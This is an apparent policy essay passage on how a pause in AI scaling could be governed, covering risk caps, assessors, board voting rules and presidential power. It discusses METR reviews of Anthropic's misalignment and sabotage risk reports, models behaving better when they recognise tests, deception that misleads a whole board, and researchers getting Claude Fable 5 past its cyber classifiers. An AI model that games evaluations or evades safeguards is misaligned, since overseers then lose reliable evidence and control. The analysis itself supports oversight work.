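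Merging three companies may also reduce risk by less than the calculation suggests. The calculation treats their risks as independent, but if all three relied on the same flawed alignment method, they would tend to fail together, and their combined risk would be closer to that of one company. A merged project would also have all three companies' staff and computers, so it might move faster than any of them did, with more risk each month.

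A project that keeps using its models during a hold still creates some risk, which accumulates the longer the hold lasts. Over five years, the length of the final hold in *AI 2040*, a steady risk of 1 percent a month adds up to about 45 percent. To keep the five-year total below 5 percent, the monthly risk would have to stay below about 0.085 percent.

A cap on the total alone would not be enough either. A project that ran at 0.5 percent a month for a year could run at about 7 percent a month for the next six months and still finish within a 40 percent total. The AI Futures Project expects the later months to be the most dangerous, so it would set the monthly cap somewhat above 1 percent. A single project would need both a monthly cap and a total cap.

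The 40 percent target depends on the assumption that China does not regulate adequately. The group would tighten the target if China did regulate adequately and relax it if China sped up. A consortium that included China would have no reason to start from 40 percent. The group acknowledges that even the 1 percent ceiling is enormously high by the standards of other industries. American aviation regulators allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

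Assessors could hardly build a track record on such estimates. If one assessor puts the risk of catastrophe at 1 percent a month and another puts it at 3 percent, their estimates imply an 89 percent and a 69 percent chance, respectively, of a year without catastrophe. Such a year would therefore favour the first assessor by only about 1.3 to 1. A project could instead score assessors on forecasts of more frequent events, such as test results or security incidents, but skill at those might not carry over to predicting a takeover.

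Assessors would also have to agree on what they were predicting. A takeover would probably happen in many steps. If assessors don't count it until more than a billion people are dead, governments may have lost the power to intervene long before then. The AI Futures Project prefers earlier signs, such as when a chief executive can no longer turn off the company's data centre, but thinks people may find it harder to agree on them.

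The group also expects companies to press assessors for low estimates. A government could press them for high ones to punish a company it disliked. Because each estimate is a judgement, nobody could prove that it was biased. Limits on computing power are cruder, since they slow safe and dangerous work alike, but officials can more easily see when someone breaks them. In a national project, the government might both run the project and appoint its assessors, so it would usually have more reason to want low estimates.

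### What assessors can see now

Anthropic already publishes something close to a safety case. In October 2025, as practice for its own policy, it released *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, along with reviews by its own staff and by METR. In the report, Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk of Anthropic's deployed models acting on their own in ways that contributed substantially to a later catastrophe.

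The misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) sets out a fuller argument in eight numbered claims, so a reader who doubts the conclusion can identify which claim to dispute. Two of the claims are that the models are unlikely to have strong concealed abilities, and that they are very unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects their behaviour everywhere. Others concern whether safeguards would limit the damage if a model were misaligned. One limitation Anthropic lists is that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale. If they do, even a good case for the present model does not establish that the next one will be safe.

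METR's reviewers, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), gave their verdict in October in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low as of July, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. They gave less credit to the company's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Some examples that Anthropic left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

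That verdict offers little support for resuming scaling. A model's limited ability is a good reason to think it is safe today, but scaling removes that reason. The case for scaling further would have to depend on safeguards and alignment training, which the reviewers found less convincing.

METR has also reviewed Anthropic's assessments of the risk that AI will automate AI research. In its review of the company's February report, METR (2026) found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), from November, covers the August report. This time METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. If crossing such a threshold is supposed to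 start a hold, a project that judges for itself whether it has crossed the threshold may start the hold late.

Access has improved since the October review. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal report, and the company could veto publication but made no redactions. On 15 October, Anthropic announced new terms in *An update on independent evaluators*. The company gave six METR staff close to employee-level access, and Kanehiro Akinai (2026) reported in the Japanese outlet Nihon Jiji Shimbun that it had also given them company hardware and a workspace. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In mid-November, OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can remove confidential information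 and ask for delays.

Redactions can still leave outsiders with little evidence to judge. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators saw extensive private data and could publish their main conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative, because it said the evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could at least disclose that evidence had been redacted. Researchers at both organisations were unsure how to interpret much of that evidence. A national project would have military as well as commercial secrets to protect, so the public would probably see even less.

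Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a real check on it, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges thinks an accountant with similar ties would probably have to withdraw from an audit. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had compared embedded evaluators to bank supervisors, but a bank supervisor's authority comes from law and the bank cannot withdraw it. Gyges is right that Anthropic can formally revoke METR's authority, although METR has still published findings that the company hosting its evaluators would not have welcomed.

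METR has also assessed several developers at once. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot study of the risk from AI agents that companies use internally. But the AI Futures Project points out that METR's work of this kind has not included the numerical estimates that a monthly ceiling would need.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, thinks it is too early to talk about verifying safety cases. She worked on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face intrusion, but writes in her own name. In her view, companies' safety claims are too imprecise to confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a model would try to escape human control. She wants outside investigators to produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Other scientists could then form their own views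 and tell which investigators were competent and which were too friendly to the company. A classified project could not publish its evidence, but it could show all of it to outside scientists with security clearance and let them write dissenting reports.

Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. In its August report, Anthropic acknowledges that its models may be aware of being evaluated more often than it believes. If they are, and if they behave better as a result, the tests could make them look safer than they are.

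Suppose assessors think there is a 20 percent chance that a model is misaligned, and that an aligned model always passes their test. If a misaligned model would pass 30 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance of misalignment to about 7 percent. If a misaligned model usually recognises the test and passes 90 percent of the time, a pass lowers the chance only to about 18 percent.

Assessors can also get evidence by auditing models before deployment, monitoring them in use and investigating incidents afterwards. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, divides oversight into these three activities and, drawing on 25 expert interviews, warns that all three may become harder. Still, a long hold would let a project monitor the same models in real work for months or years, which companies that replace their models every few months cannot do.

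### Binding estimates or advice

METR's findings do not oblige any company to stop, and companies can loosen their own promises. In *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports Nathan Calvin's complaint that Anthropic's current scaling policy drops its commitment to slow down or stop on its own when it cannot give enough assurance about risk. Amodei defended the change as necessary for flexibility.

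Hastings-Woodhouse considers two American nuclear bodies as models for an AI project. The Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board can inspect weapons facilities, and the Department of Energy must respond to its recommendations but need not accept them. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission makes binding rules. She wants Congress to give an AI project's board binding power over training and internal deployment, limited as far as possible to technical safety. Her proposed risk-monitoring team would only inform the board. Under the AI Futures Project's proposal, the assessors' average determines whether a company has broken the limit.

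If an estimate is binding, leaders cannot ignore it, but they have more reason to interfere with it. When 1.1 percent stops the project and 0.9 percent does not, they will choose assessors with that in mind, and an assessor who thinks a halt would be disastrous may report a lower number than they believe. That would again mix facts and values, which the National Research Council warned about. Advisory assessors are under less pressure, but a director in a hurry can disregard them.

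A project could instead leave the decision to the board but let nobody in the project change the assessors' estimate. A board that wanted to exceed the limit would have to record why it thought the risk was worth taking. The board could still decide badly, but later reviewers could tell whether the assessors had underestimated the danger or the board had knowingly accepted it.

### The physicists' advice in 1945 and 1949

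The United States has twice asked physicists from its atomic bomb programme for advice on a decision of this size, and the advice was not binding in either case.

In May 1945 the secretary of war, Henry Stimson, set up the Interim Committee to advise on atomic energy, including the use of the bomb against Japan. Four physicists, Robert Oppenheimer, Enrico Fermi, Ernest Lawrence and Arthur Compton, formed its scientific panel. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that they were not full members and that the government had created the panel partly to appease scientists who worried about first use of the bomb and an arms race with the Soviet Union.

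The committee recommended using the bomb on 1 June. On 16 June the panel reported that it could propose no technical demonstration likely to end the war and saw no acceptable alternative to military use. Its four members added that scientists had no special competence in political and military problems. Others in the programme disagreed. A group led by James Franck had already called for a demonstration in an uninhabited place, and in July Leo Szilard collected about 70 signatures for a petition to President Truman, who probably did not see it before the bombing.

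The General Advisory Committee had a firmer legal basis, because Congress created it in 1946 to advise the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency that developed American nuclear weapons. Its nine members included Fermi and Oppenheimer, who was chairman.

On 29 August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb, sooner than most American officials had expected. Lawrence and the physicist Edward Teller, along with Lewis Strauss, one of the five atomic energy commissioners, began pressing for a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb, which would use nuclear fusion and could be hundreds of times more powerful than the bombs of 1945. The commission asked the committee for its view, and eight of the committee's nine members met over the last weekend of October.

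All eight committee members opposed a crash programme. They estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing the weapon within five years, but nobody yet had a design they could be sure would work. The effort would also use reactor capacity that could otherwise make plutonium for atomic bombs, which the committee wanted more of.

Six members, including Oppenheimer, went further and wrote that the country should never build a hydrogen bomb, because it might become "a weapon of genocide". Fermi and Isidor Rabi instead proposed that the United States invite other countries to join it in pledging not to develop the weapon. They argued that other countries could probably detect a test and that America's existing atomic bombs would be enough to answer a violation. The absent member, Glenn Seaborg, had written that he disliked the prospect of building the weapon but could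 not conclude that the country should refrain.

The commissioners split three to two against the programme. Strauss and Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, wrote directly to Truman in support of it. The Joint Chiefs of Staff advised that it would be intolerable for the Soviet Union to have the weapon when the United States did not. In November Truman referred the question to Secretary of State Dean Acheson, Defence Secretary Louis Johnson and David Lilienthal, the commission's chairman. Lilienthal had serious doubts but signed their recommendation to go ahead.

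The three met with Truman on 31 January 1950, for about seven minutes by participants' accounts. Truman asked whether the Soviets could build the bomb, was told that they could, and approved the recommendation. At first, his order mainly covered work to find out whether a hydrogen bomb was feasible. Within six weeks, after the physicist Klaus Fuchs had confessed to passing atomic secrets to the Soviet Union, Truman also approved preparations to produce it in quantity.

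The committee's technical doubts were well founded because the design that Teller favoured in 1949 did not work. But he and Stanislaw Ulam found a different one in 1951, and in November 1952 the United States tested a device about 700 times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested a much smaller weapon with fusion fuel in 1953 and a full-scale design in 1955. Nobody can know whether Stalin would have honoured a pledge, but Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet weapons, doubted in his *Memoirs* that American restraint would have changed Soviet policy.

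The committee had combined an estimate of whether the bomb would work with a judgement about whether anyone should have it. Truman could reject the judgement without disputing the estimate, and he never had to respond to either in writing. If the committee's vote had been binding, eight unelected scientists would have settled a question that depended largely on morality and Soviet intentions, about which they had no special knowledge.

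In 1954 the Atomic Energy Commission upheld the removal of Oppenheimer's security clearance. The charges against him included his opposition to the hydrogen bomb, although the commission based its final ruling on his character and associations. Assessors in a secret AI project would also need clearances, and could lose access to the evidence if the officials they criticised could withdraw those clearances.

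## The board that votes on resuming

Hastings-Woodhouse wants Congress to create a civilian-led board of technical experts who can judge a safety case for themselves and whose vote would bind the AI project. The project's leaders would then have less freedom than Truman had in 1950, when he could approve the hydrogen bomb without answering the physicists who had opposed it. She does not say how many members the board should have, how large a supermajority it should need or how anyone could remove a member, and those details largely determine how effective a binding vote would be.

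### Who sits and who appoints them

Her main model for appointments is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates its members, up to five in all, and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to one party. By law they must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people to help the president choose. Presidents appoint the five members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in much the same way, but the law doesn't require them to have a particular level of expertise.

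It is hard to say who counts as an expert on AI risk. Hastings-Woodhouse warns against treating a publication record in machine learning as a qualification. Informal polling at NeurIPS, the field's leading conference, found that many researchers did not know the term "artificial general intelligence" (AGI). Researchers at AI companies expect AGI much sooner than academics do, and people who work on AI safety rate the risks higher than machine learning researchers in general. A president who appointed only qualified people could therefore still get either a cautious board or a bold one.

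She suggests recruiting from the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and from independent groups such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI, because the project may already have drafted many of the companies' staff. She also mentions people who test and evaluate defence technology. They would know less about AI but be less likely to share the AI researchers' assumptions.

A board needs its seats filled, however good the candidates are. The nuclear safety board needs three members for a quorum. The DNFSB Office of the Inspector General (2025) reports that the board fell to two in January 2025, when its former chair retired, and that the acting chair's term ended that October. By July 2026 Patricia Lee was the only member left, according to Exchange Monitor's *DOE still restricting access to federal nuclear defense safety watchdog*. The Spokesman-Review had warned that after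 a year without a quorum the board would lose the power to make formal recommendations. A full board can have problems too. GAO's *Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board* (2025), a review by Congress's audit agency, describes earlier assessments that blamed hostile relations among the members for a decline in the board's effectiveness.

A president could prolong or end a hold by nominating nobody to the AI board, depending on whether the default is to hold or resume scaling. Congress could reduce both risks by letting members serve until the Senate confirms their successors.

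### Dismissal after *Trump v. Slaughter*

For about ninety years, Congress protected the members of many federal boards by letting the president dismiss them only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. On 29 June 2026, the U.S. Supreme Court struck down that protection for the Federal Trade Commission by six votes to three in *Trump v. Slaughter*. President Trump had dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without accusing her of misconduct, telling her that her service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. The majority reasoned that the Constitution gives executive power to the president, who must therefore be able to dismiss anyone who exercises it. They overruled *Humphrey's Executor*, the 1935 decision Congress had relied on when it set up independent agencies.

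The ruling directly covers only one commission. The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026) concludes that the members of dozens of similar bodies "likely now serve at the pleasure of the President". The Regulatory Review's *The End of NRC Independence and the Future of Nuclear Safety* (2026), an opinion essay, treats the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's independence as already gone. Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a member of that commission, before the Court ruled. The essay is probably right, because the commission makes binding rules for private companies and the Court counts that as executive power.

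An AI board with binding power would almost certainly be in the same position. If companies did the work under contract, the board would give orders to private firms. If a public agency did it, the board would direct that agency's operations, which is hard to describe as anything but executive.

The Court left a few exceptions open, including one for the Federal Reserve. According to Ballotpedia, the justices voted 5–4 the same day in *Trump v. Cook* to keep an injunction that stops Trump from removing Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor, while her case continues. But they linked the central bank's special position to the First and Second Banks of the United States, which date from the country's early decades, and an AI board has no similar historical precedent. The Court also did not decide whether Congress may protect the judges of specialised bodies such as the Tax Court from removal,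 but a board that approves training runs has little in common with a court.

The exception most useful to an AI project is for offices that exercise no executive power. The justices contrasted the power to bring lawsuits with powers to investigate and inform, which may merely help Congress legislate. Congress therefore has a better chance of protecting people from dismissal if they only study the project and report on it. It can probably give a body binding votes or protect its members from dismissal, but not both. It could instead create two bodies, with protected assessors who send Congress their estimate of the risk and an unprotected board that votes on it. The president could still replace the board, but would find it harder to replace the assessors' estimate.

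Congress can also make dismissal less useful. The Congressional Research Service lists quorum rules, supermajority votes and Senate confirmation among the tools still available after the ruling. For example, if a seven-member board needs five votes to resume scaling and splits four to three in favor, the hold continues. If the president dismisses the three opponents, the remaining four still cannot approve resumption until the Senate confirms a fifth supporter. If the law instead required two thirds of sitting members, those four could approve it immediately. The statute should therefore require a fixed number of votes rather than a fraction of the sitting members, and bar temporary members whom the Senate has not confirmed.

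Limits on how many board members can come from one party help less than they seem to. The Congressional Research Service notes that the president's party usually holds a bare majority on such boards, so a supermajority rule would require at least one vote from the other side. But these limits do not force a president to fill the remaining seats. After the dismissals of March 2025, only Republicans remained on the Federal Trade Commission.

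None of this stops a member from casting whichever vote is most likely to keep them in the job. Courts may offer some help, because a board whose members can be dismissed still has to obey its statute. The Regulatory Review points out that judges can hold the nuclear commission to its legal duty to give "reasonable assurance of adequate protection to public health and safety". Congress could write a similar duty for an AI board. But judges usually review a licence after an agency has granted it, and they are not experts in the technology. A ruling months later would be useless for a training run that might get out of control, unless the run had to wait for the ruling.

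### What the board may decide

Hastings-Woodhouse would have the board mainly decide whether to train a large model at a new level of computing power, and whether to use a trained model for particular kinds of research inside the project. The board would also approve the plan for automated research, including how much authority AI systems could have. She wants a hard limit on how much those systems may speed up the work, because if research moved thirty times faster, people might need thirty times as many hours to review it.

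The members of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission set policy on reactor safety and make the final decision in disputes and appeals. They delegate much of the other work, including most licensing of individual plants, within their agency of nearly 3,000 employees. An AI board would oversee one project instead of 54 power plants, so it could decide the largest cases itself. Staff could handle the many small training runs for finding bugs or adjusting settings. Board members would have the same access to data centres, information and people that on-site contractors have.

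She would not let the board decide strategy, partly to limit how much power it accumulates. The board could order a halt, but it would not decide whether or how to negotiate with rival states afterwards. In a footnote she concedes that there is no sharp line between the two kinds of decision. Worry about a competitor could lead members to tolerate more risk, even if they don't intend to. She gives the example of a model that the government wants to use for forecasting. The board could test whether the model invents misleading predictions, but it could not determine on technical grounds whether the model's forecasts would become self-fulfilling or how adversaries would react to them.

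Suppose the project's limit is a 1 percent risk of catastrophe for each training run, and the next run carries a 2 percent risk. Intelligence officers report that a rival will train a similar model within six months at a 10 percent risk, but would stop if the project trained its model first. Board members who ignore the rival will refuse the run, which may leave the world in more danger. If they take the rival into account, they are making a strategic decision based on an intelligence report they are poorly placed to check.

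The 1 percent limit is partly strategic, like the AI Futures Project's ceiling, which depends on what China does. But Hastings-Woodhouse asks the board to set the acceptable levels of risk, so the board's work again involves strategy.

Elected leaders could instead set the limit on risk in advance and leave the board to judge only whether a proposed step falls below it. If the limit were 1 percent and the president wanted to accept 2 percent because of a rival, the president would have to raise the limit openly rather than press the board to lower its estimate. The division would still be imperfect, because when estimates run from 0.5 to 3 percent, a member who fears the rival may trust the lower ones. But people could at least see who had decided how much risk to take.

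### Advice that must be answered

Congress has tried a weaker alternative to a binding vote. Under the U.S. Code's *Board recommendations* (2023), the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board sends the energy secretary a draft of each recommendation and allows 30 days for comments. After the board publishes the final version, the secretary has 45 days to accept or reject it, and the board can grant another 45. If the secretary rejects it, the board repeats or revises its advice. The secretary then has 30 days to make a final decision, publish the reasons unless they are classified, and report them to committees in both houses of Congress. Without an extension, these periods total 105 days.

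A faster process applies when a threat is imminent or severe. The board sends its advice to the president as well as the secretary, and the president decides and must promptly give Congress the reasons. If a law like this had applied in 1950, Truman could still have ordered work on the hydrogen bomb, but he would have had to explain to Congress why he rejected the scientists' advice.

For a duty to answer to protect a hold on an AI project, the law would also have to keep the hold in place until the secretary replies. Otherwise, the project could resume training on the first day and might finish the run before the reply was due.

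The procedure also depends on the department's cooperation. The board is legally entitled to "prompt and unfettered access" to facilities, people and information. In a July letter to Congress, Lee (2026) reported that the Department of Energy had explicitly refused eight requests in six months. Lee called the board's access problems the most significant in its history. The department withheld the technical reviews behind permanent exemptions from safety rules at Pantex, a Texas plant that assembles and dismantles nuclear weapons, because it regarded them as internal documents. The board also could not complete a review of the electrical testers that protect nuclear explosives there from stray current. Neugeboren (2026) reported in *Here's why a top safety watchdog can't get full access* that the board still lacked full access to the government's nuclear site in Nevada in November.

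Managers of an AI project could refuse requests in much the same way, for instance by calling test results preliminary until they were ready to present them. Unlike the nuclear board, a board with a binding vote could then refuse to let the project go ahead. If the project needs five votes and has to prove its own case, members who cannot see the evidence can vote no.

Binding power is also safer in a body that does not build the systems it judges. The Atomic Energy Commission both promoted nuclear power and regulated it. After many people had come to see this arrangement as a failure, Congress divided the two jobs in 1974 and gave safety regulation to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission. An AI project would have the same conflict of interest if its head chaired the board.

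### What a project would inherit from the companies

A consolidated project would probably adopt the practices of the companies it absorbed, where executives make the decision. Under the scaling policy Anthropic had in 2025, its chief executive and its responsible scaling officer, who was in charge of the policy, decided whether the evidence allowed a model to go ahead. They then informed the board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of outsiders with power to appoint directors. Under OpenAI's 2025 framework, an internal Safety Advisory Group made a recommendation, leadership decided, and a safety committee of the board could reverse the decision. Google DeepMind's framework left approval to internal governance bodies. The companies revise these documents often, and Anthropic has since changed its policy.

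None of these arrangements required a supermajority of people from outside management. Staff who moved into a national project would be used to writing a report for one or two executives and getting an answer quickly. Unless the law required otherwise, the project would probably end up with a director who had the final say and chose the members of the safety group.

### How many votes

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a simple majority for low-risk decisions that are easy to reverse, such as approving a new test or changing a reporting rule. She would consider supermajorities for decisions that may be irreversible, such as resuming training after a pause.

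Requiring more votes for approval makes a board less likely to approve an unsafe step. In a hypothetical board of seven, each member misjudges a proposed step 30 percent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that exactly k members are wrong is C(7, k) × 0.3^k × 0.7^(7 − k). Summing this for k = 4 to 7 gives a 12.6 percent chance that a simple majority approves an unsafe step. If approval needs five votes, the chance is 2.9 percent.

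| Rule | Unsafe step approved | Safe step approved |
|---|---|---|
| Four of seven, one vote | 12.6% | 87.4% |
| Five of seven, one vote | 2.9% | 64.7% |
| Six of seven, one vote | 0.4% | 32.9% |
| Five of seven, up to two votes | 5.7% | 87.5% |
| Five of seven, up to eight votes | 21% | over 99.9% |

Requiring five votes instead of four prevents about 10 wrong approvals for every 100 unsafe proposals, but it also blocks about 23 more of every 100 safe ones. If the project proposes safe and unsafe steps equally often, the stricter rule is better when a wrong approval does more than about 2.3 times as much harm as a wrong refusal. If only one proposal in ten is unsafe, that threshold rises to about 21 times. People who think a wrong approval could end human control of the future will readily believe that the harm exceeds either threshold. Those who expect the hold to collapse into a race if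 it lasts much longer may not, because they think a wrong refusal can also lead to catastrophe.

A supermajority requirement has the opposite effect if it applies to keeping the hold. Suppose scaling is still unsafe, and the hold lapses unless five of the seven vote to renew it. The same members would fail to renew it 35 percent of the time. A legislature that wanted a cautious rule could easily write a reckless one by requiring a supermajority to renew the hold instead of to resume scaling.

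Vacancies and pressure on members also change the odds. If two of the seven seats are vacant and the law still requires five votes, the remaining members must be unanimous, and they approve a safe step only 17 percent of the time. If all seven seats are filled but three members vote yes on everything because they fear dismissal, an unsafe step needs only two mistaken votes from the other four, and the chance of approving it rises from 2.9 to about 35 percent.

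### Mistakes that members share

The figures in the table depend on members making their mistakes independently. Real members would read the same safety case, see the same test results and question the same engineers. If a model had learned to behave well in tests, it could mislead all seven at once.

Suppose that in one unsafe proposal out of five, the evidence is so misleading that each member has a 90 percent chance of getting it wrong. In the other four, each member errs 15 percent of the time. Each member is still wrong 30 percent of the time overall, but a simple majority now approves 20.9 percent of unsafe steps, and a five-vote rule approves 19.6 percent. The extra vote removes only about 6 percent of the wrong approvals, compared with more than three quarters when mistakes were independent.

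Better evidence would prevent more wrong approvals than a higher threshold would. If a second test, designed by people who had not seen the first, exposed the deception half the time, wrong approvals under the five-vote rule would fall to about 10 percent. The board could commission such tests from separate teams and keep them from comparing results until all had reported. Members could also write down their votes before discussing the case, so that one confident colleague did not sway everyone. Appointing people from different fields would help too, because even excellent members might all miss the same thing if they came entirely from a few AI safety groups that use similar methods.

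### Asking again

The project can ask again after the board refuses, and it needs only one approval. If the board's mistakes are independent from vote to vote, the chance that it approves the same unsafe step at least once rises from 2.9 percent with one vote to about 21 percent with eight.

Banning resubmission would be too strict, because the five-vote rule refuses about a third of safe steps. Allowing one resubmission raises approvals to 87.5 percent of safe steps and 5.7 percent of unsafe ones. That is better than a single vote by simple majority, which approves about as many safe steps but more than twice as many unsafe ones. If approval on the second vote required six votes, the board would approve about 76 percent of safe steps and 3.2 percent of unsafe ones.

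These results assume that members judge the case afresh each time. If nothing has changed since the last vote, most will repeat their answer, and those who switch may do so because they are tired or under pressure. The board could therefore refuse to hear a proposal again until the project has new evidence or has changed the model, and could also require the project to wait several months. It could also attach the reasons for each earlier refusal to the new application, so that new members know what their predecessors objected to.

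Such limits do little when misleading evidence causes the mistakes. In the example with shared errors, holding eight votes instead of one raises the chance of a wrong approval only from 19.6 to about 21 percent, because a board misled by the evidence usually approves the step on the first vote.

The rules would also have to define when two proposals are the same. Otherwise, a project could make a refused training run 5 percent smaller, rename the model and claim that the board had never considered it. The rules would prevent this if they counted all proposals aimed at the same level of capability as one step, provided the people who estimate the capability do not work for the team that wants to train the model.

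## What a president can order alone

A board's binding vote limits a president only if the president has no other way to stop or restart scaling. In a state-run project, a president could order staff to start or halt a training run unless a statute forbade it. In a contractor-run project, the president could do so through the contracts. A president who wants to stop a company spending its own money needs a power that Congress has already granted, or must claim one directly under the Constitution.

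Congress has never decided who may halt an AI system, and Perez finds that state AI laws require reports and assessments but give no one the power to stop a system. A president who wants a hold before Congress acts must therefore use powers that Congress granted for other purposes. The Trump administration did something similar in June 2026, when it used export law to restrict two of Anthropic's models.

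### The case for leaving it to one person

In *Federalist* No. 70 (1788), Alexander Hamilton argued that a single executive acts with "decision, activity, secrecy, and dispatch", and that the public can more easily tell whom to blame. If intelligence officers learned on a Saturday night that a foreign agent was tampering with a training run, a president could stop the run within the hour, as Hastings-Woodhouse's design allows, without revealing the source to hundreds of legislators. The president also conducts diplomacy. If China offered to stop training on Monday as long as the United States did too, only the president could accept in time.

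These advantages apply mostly to starting a hold. A project rarely needs to resume scaling within the hour, and a president who consults nobody is less likely to hear about a mistake. Accountability is also weaker when the decision is secret, because voters cannot punish a president for a training run they have never heard of. A second-term president will not face voters again even if they find out.

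A hold that depends on one president may end when that president leaves office. Suppose the winner of each presidential election has a 30 percent chance of ending the hold at inauguration. A five-year hold always spans at least one inauguration, and if it is equally likely to begin at any point in the four-year cycle, it spans two about a quarter of the time. Its chance of lasting the full five years would be about 65 percent, even if nothing else threatened it. Foreign governments can do the same calculation. President Obama entered the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran on his own authority, not through a treaty, and President Trump left it in 2018 without a vote in Congress.

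### The directive of 12 June

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released one model in two forms. The public got Claude Fable 5, in which smaller AI systems called classifiers blocked requests that might help with cyberattacks. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a small group of organisations that defend computer systems could use it. Researchers at Amazon prompted Fable 5 to identify software vulnerabilities despite the classifiers, and in one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. The government learned of their report.

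At 5.21 p.m. on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick. He told the company it needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees in the United States, could use either model anywhere in the world. Gizmodo reported that the company had less than ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality that quickly, so it cut off all of them.

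Anthropic objected the same day in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). It wrote that it had received only verbal evidence of a narrow bypass. It argued that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known, and that other public models could find them without any bypass. Applying the same standard to every company, it said, would "essentially halt all new model deployments". Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted a statute to set out a transparent and fair process.

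David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, gave a different account, which the law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) summarised in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. Sacks said officials had asked Anthropic to fix the bypass or withdraw the model, and had turned to export controls only after it refused. He thought the bypass could help someone operate a cyber weapon.

Outsiders could not settle the disagreement, because the government published almost no evidence. The letter became public only when Bloomberg printed it on 16 June. According to Gizmodo, Lutnick had not mentioned cybersecurity in it. One of the rules he cited concerns military and intelligence uses of American technology, but Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that he did not explain which of those uses the models made possible. Some observers suspected that the administration was singling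 out a company it was already fighting in court. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026) suggests that the Commerce Department could have ended such speculation by publicly explaining what the threat was and what steps would remove it.

In July, members of the House questioned Jeffrey Kessler, the under secretary in charge of Commerce's export-control bureau. He testified that no other department had reviewed the decision and that the law did not require it (S&P Global, 2026). The departments of State, Defense and Energy review ordinary applications for export licences, but they need not approve a letter telling a single company that it must apply for a licence. Kessler said the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks". When members pressed him on whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said this was the job of the Center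 for AI Standards and Innovation, elsewhere in the Commerce Department.

He would not confirm or deny a report that Amazon's chief executive had taken concerns about the model to the White House. Amazon invests in Anthropic and is one of its suppliers of computing power. An essay in War on the Rocks uses the episode to argue for a dedicated agency, because without one the government may act on corporate claims that nobody has checked. The center could have checked Amazon's claims, but the administration has not shown that it examined them before Lutnick signed the letter.

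### How the models came back

Anthropic writes in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it spent the next two weeks reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. It trained a new classifier that blocked the reported technique in more than 99 percent of cases but also blocked harmless coding requests more often. Researchers from the center tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic also gave the same task to eight other models, including some much weaker ones, and found that all of them could write the exploit code that had caused the alarm.

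On 26 June Lutnick allowed a group of trusted organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that he did not yet exempt Fable 5. On 30 June he wrote that a licence was "no longer required" for either model, according to Cybersecurity News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026). Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

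The same official imposed, narrowed and ended the restriction. He had not published conditions for ending it, so people outside the talks cannot tell what persuaded him. The new classifier may have been enough, but Anthropic also committed to giving the government earlier access to its models, prompt warnings about new bypasses and computing power for government research. These may all be useful, but an official who can lift a restriction in private talks can also demand concessions that have little to do with the original danger.

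The directive stopped people from using two models but did not stop Anthropic from training others, so it was not a hold on scaling. It may still have slowed the company's research, because foreign staff lost access to its best models for two weeks. Rozenshtein warned that such a control might shut out some of the researchers needed to fix the problem.

### OpenAI's delay and Executive Order 14,409

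The government got a similar result from OpenAI without an order. On 26 June the company released its GPT-5.6 models only to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with the government. Officials had asked it to limit the release (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*). According to Perez, OpenAI complied under protest and opened the models to the public on 9 July. The arrangement rested on voluntary agreements that began in 2024.

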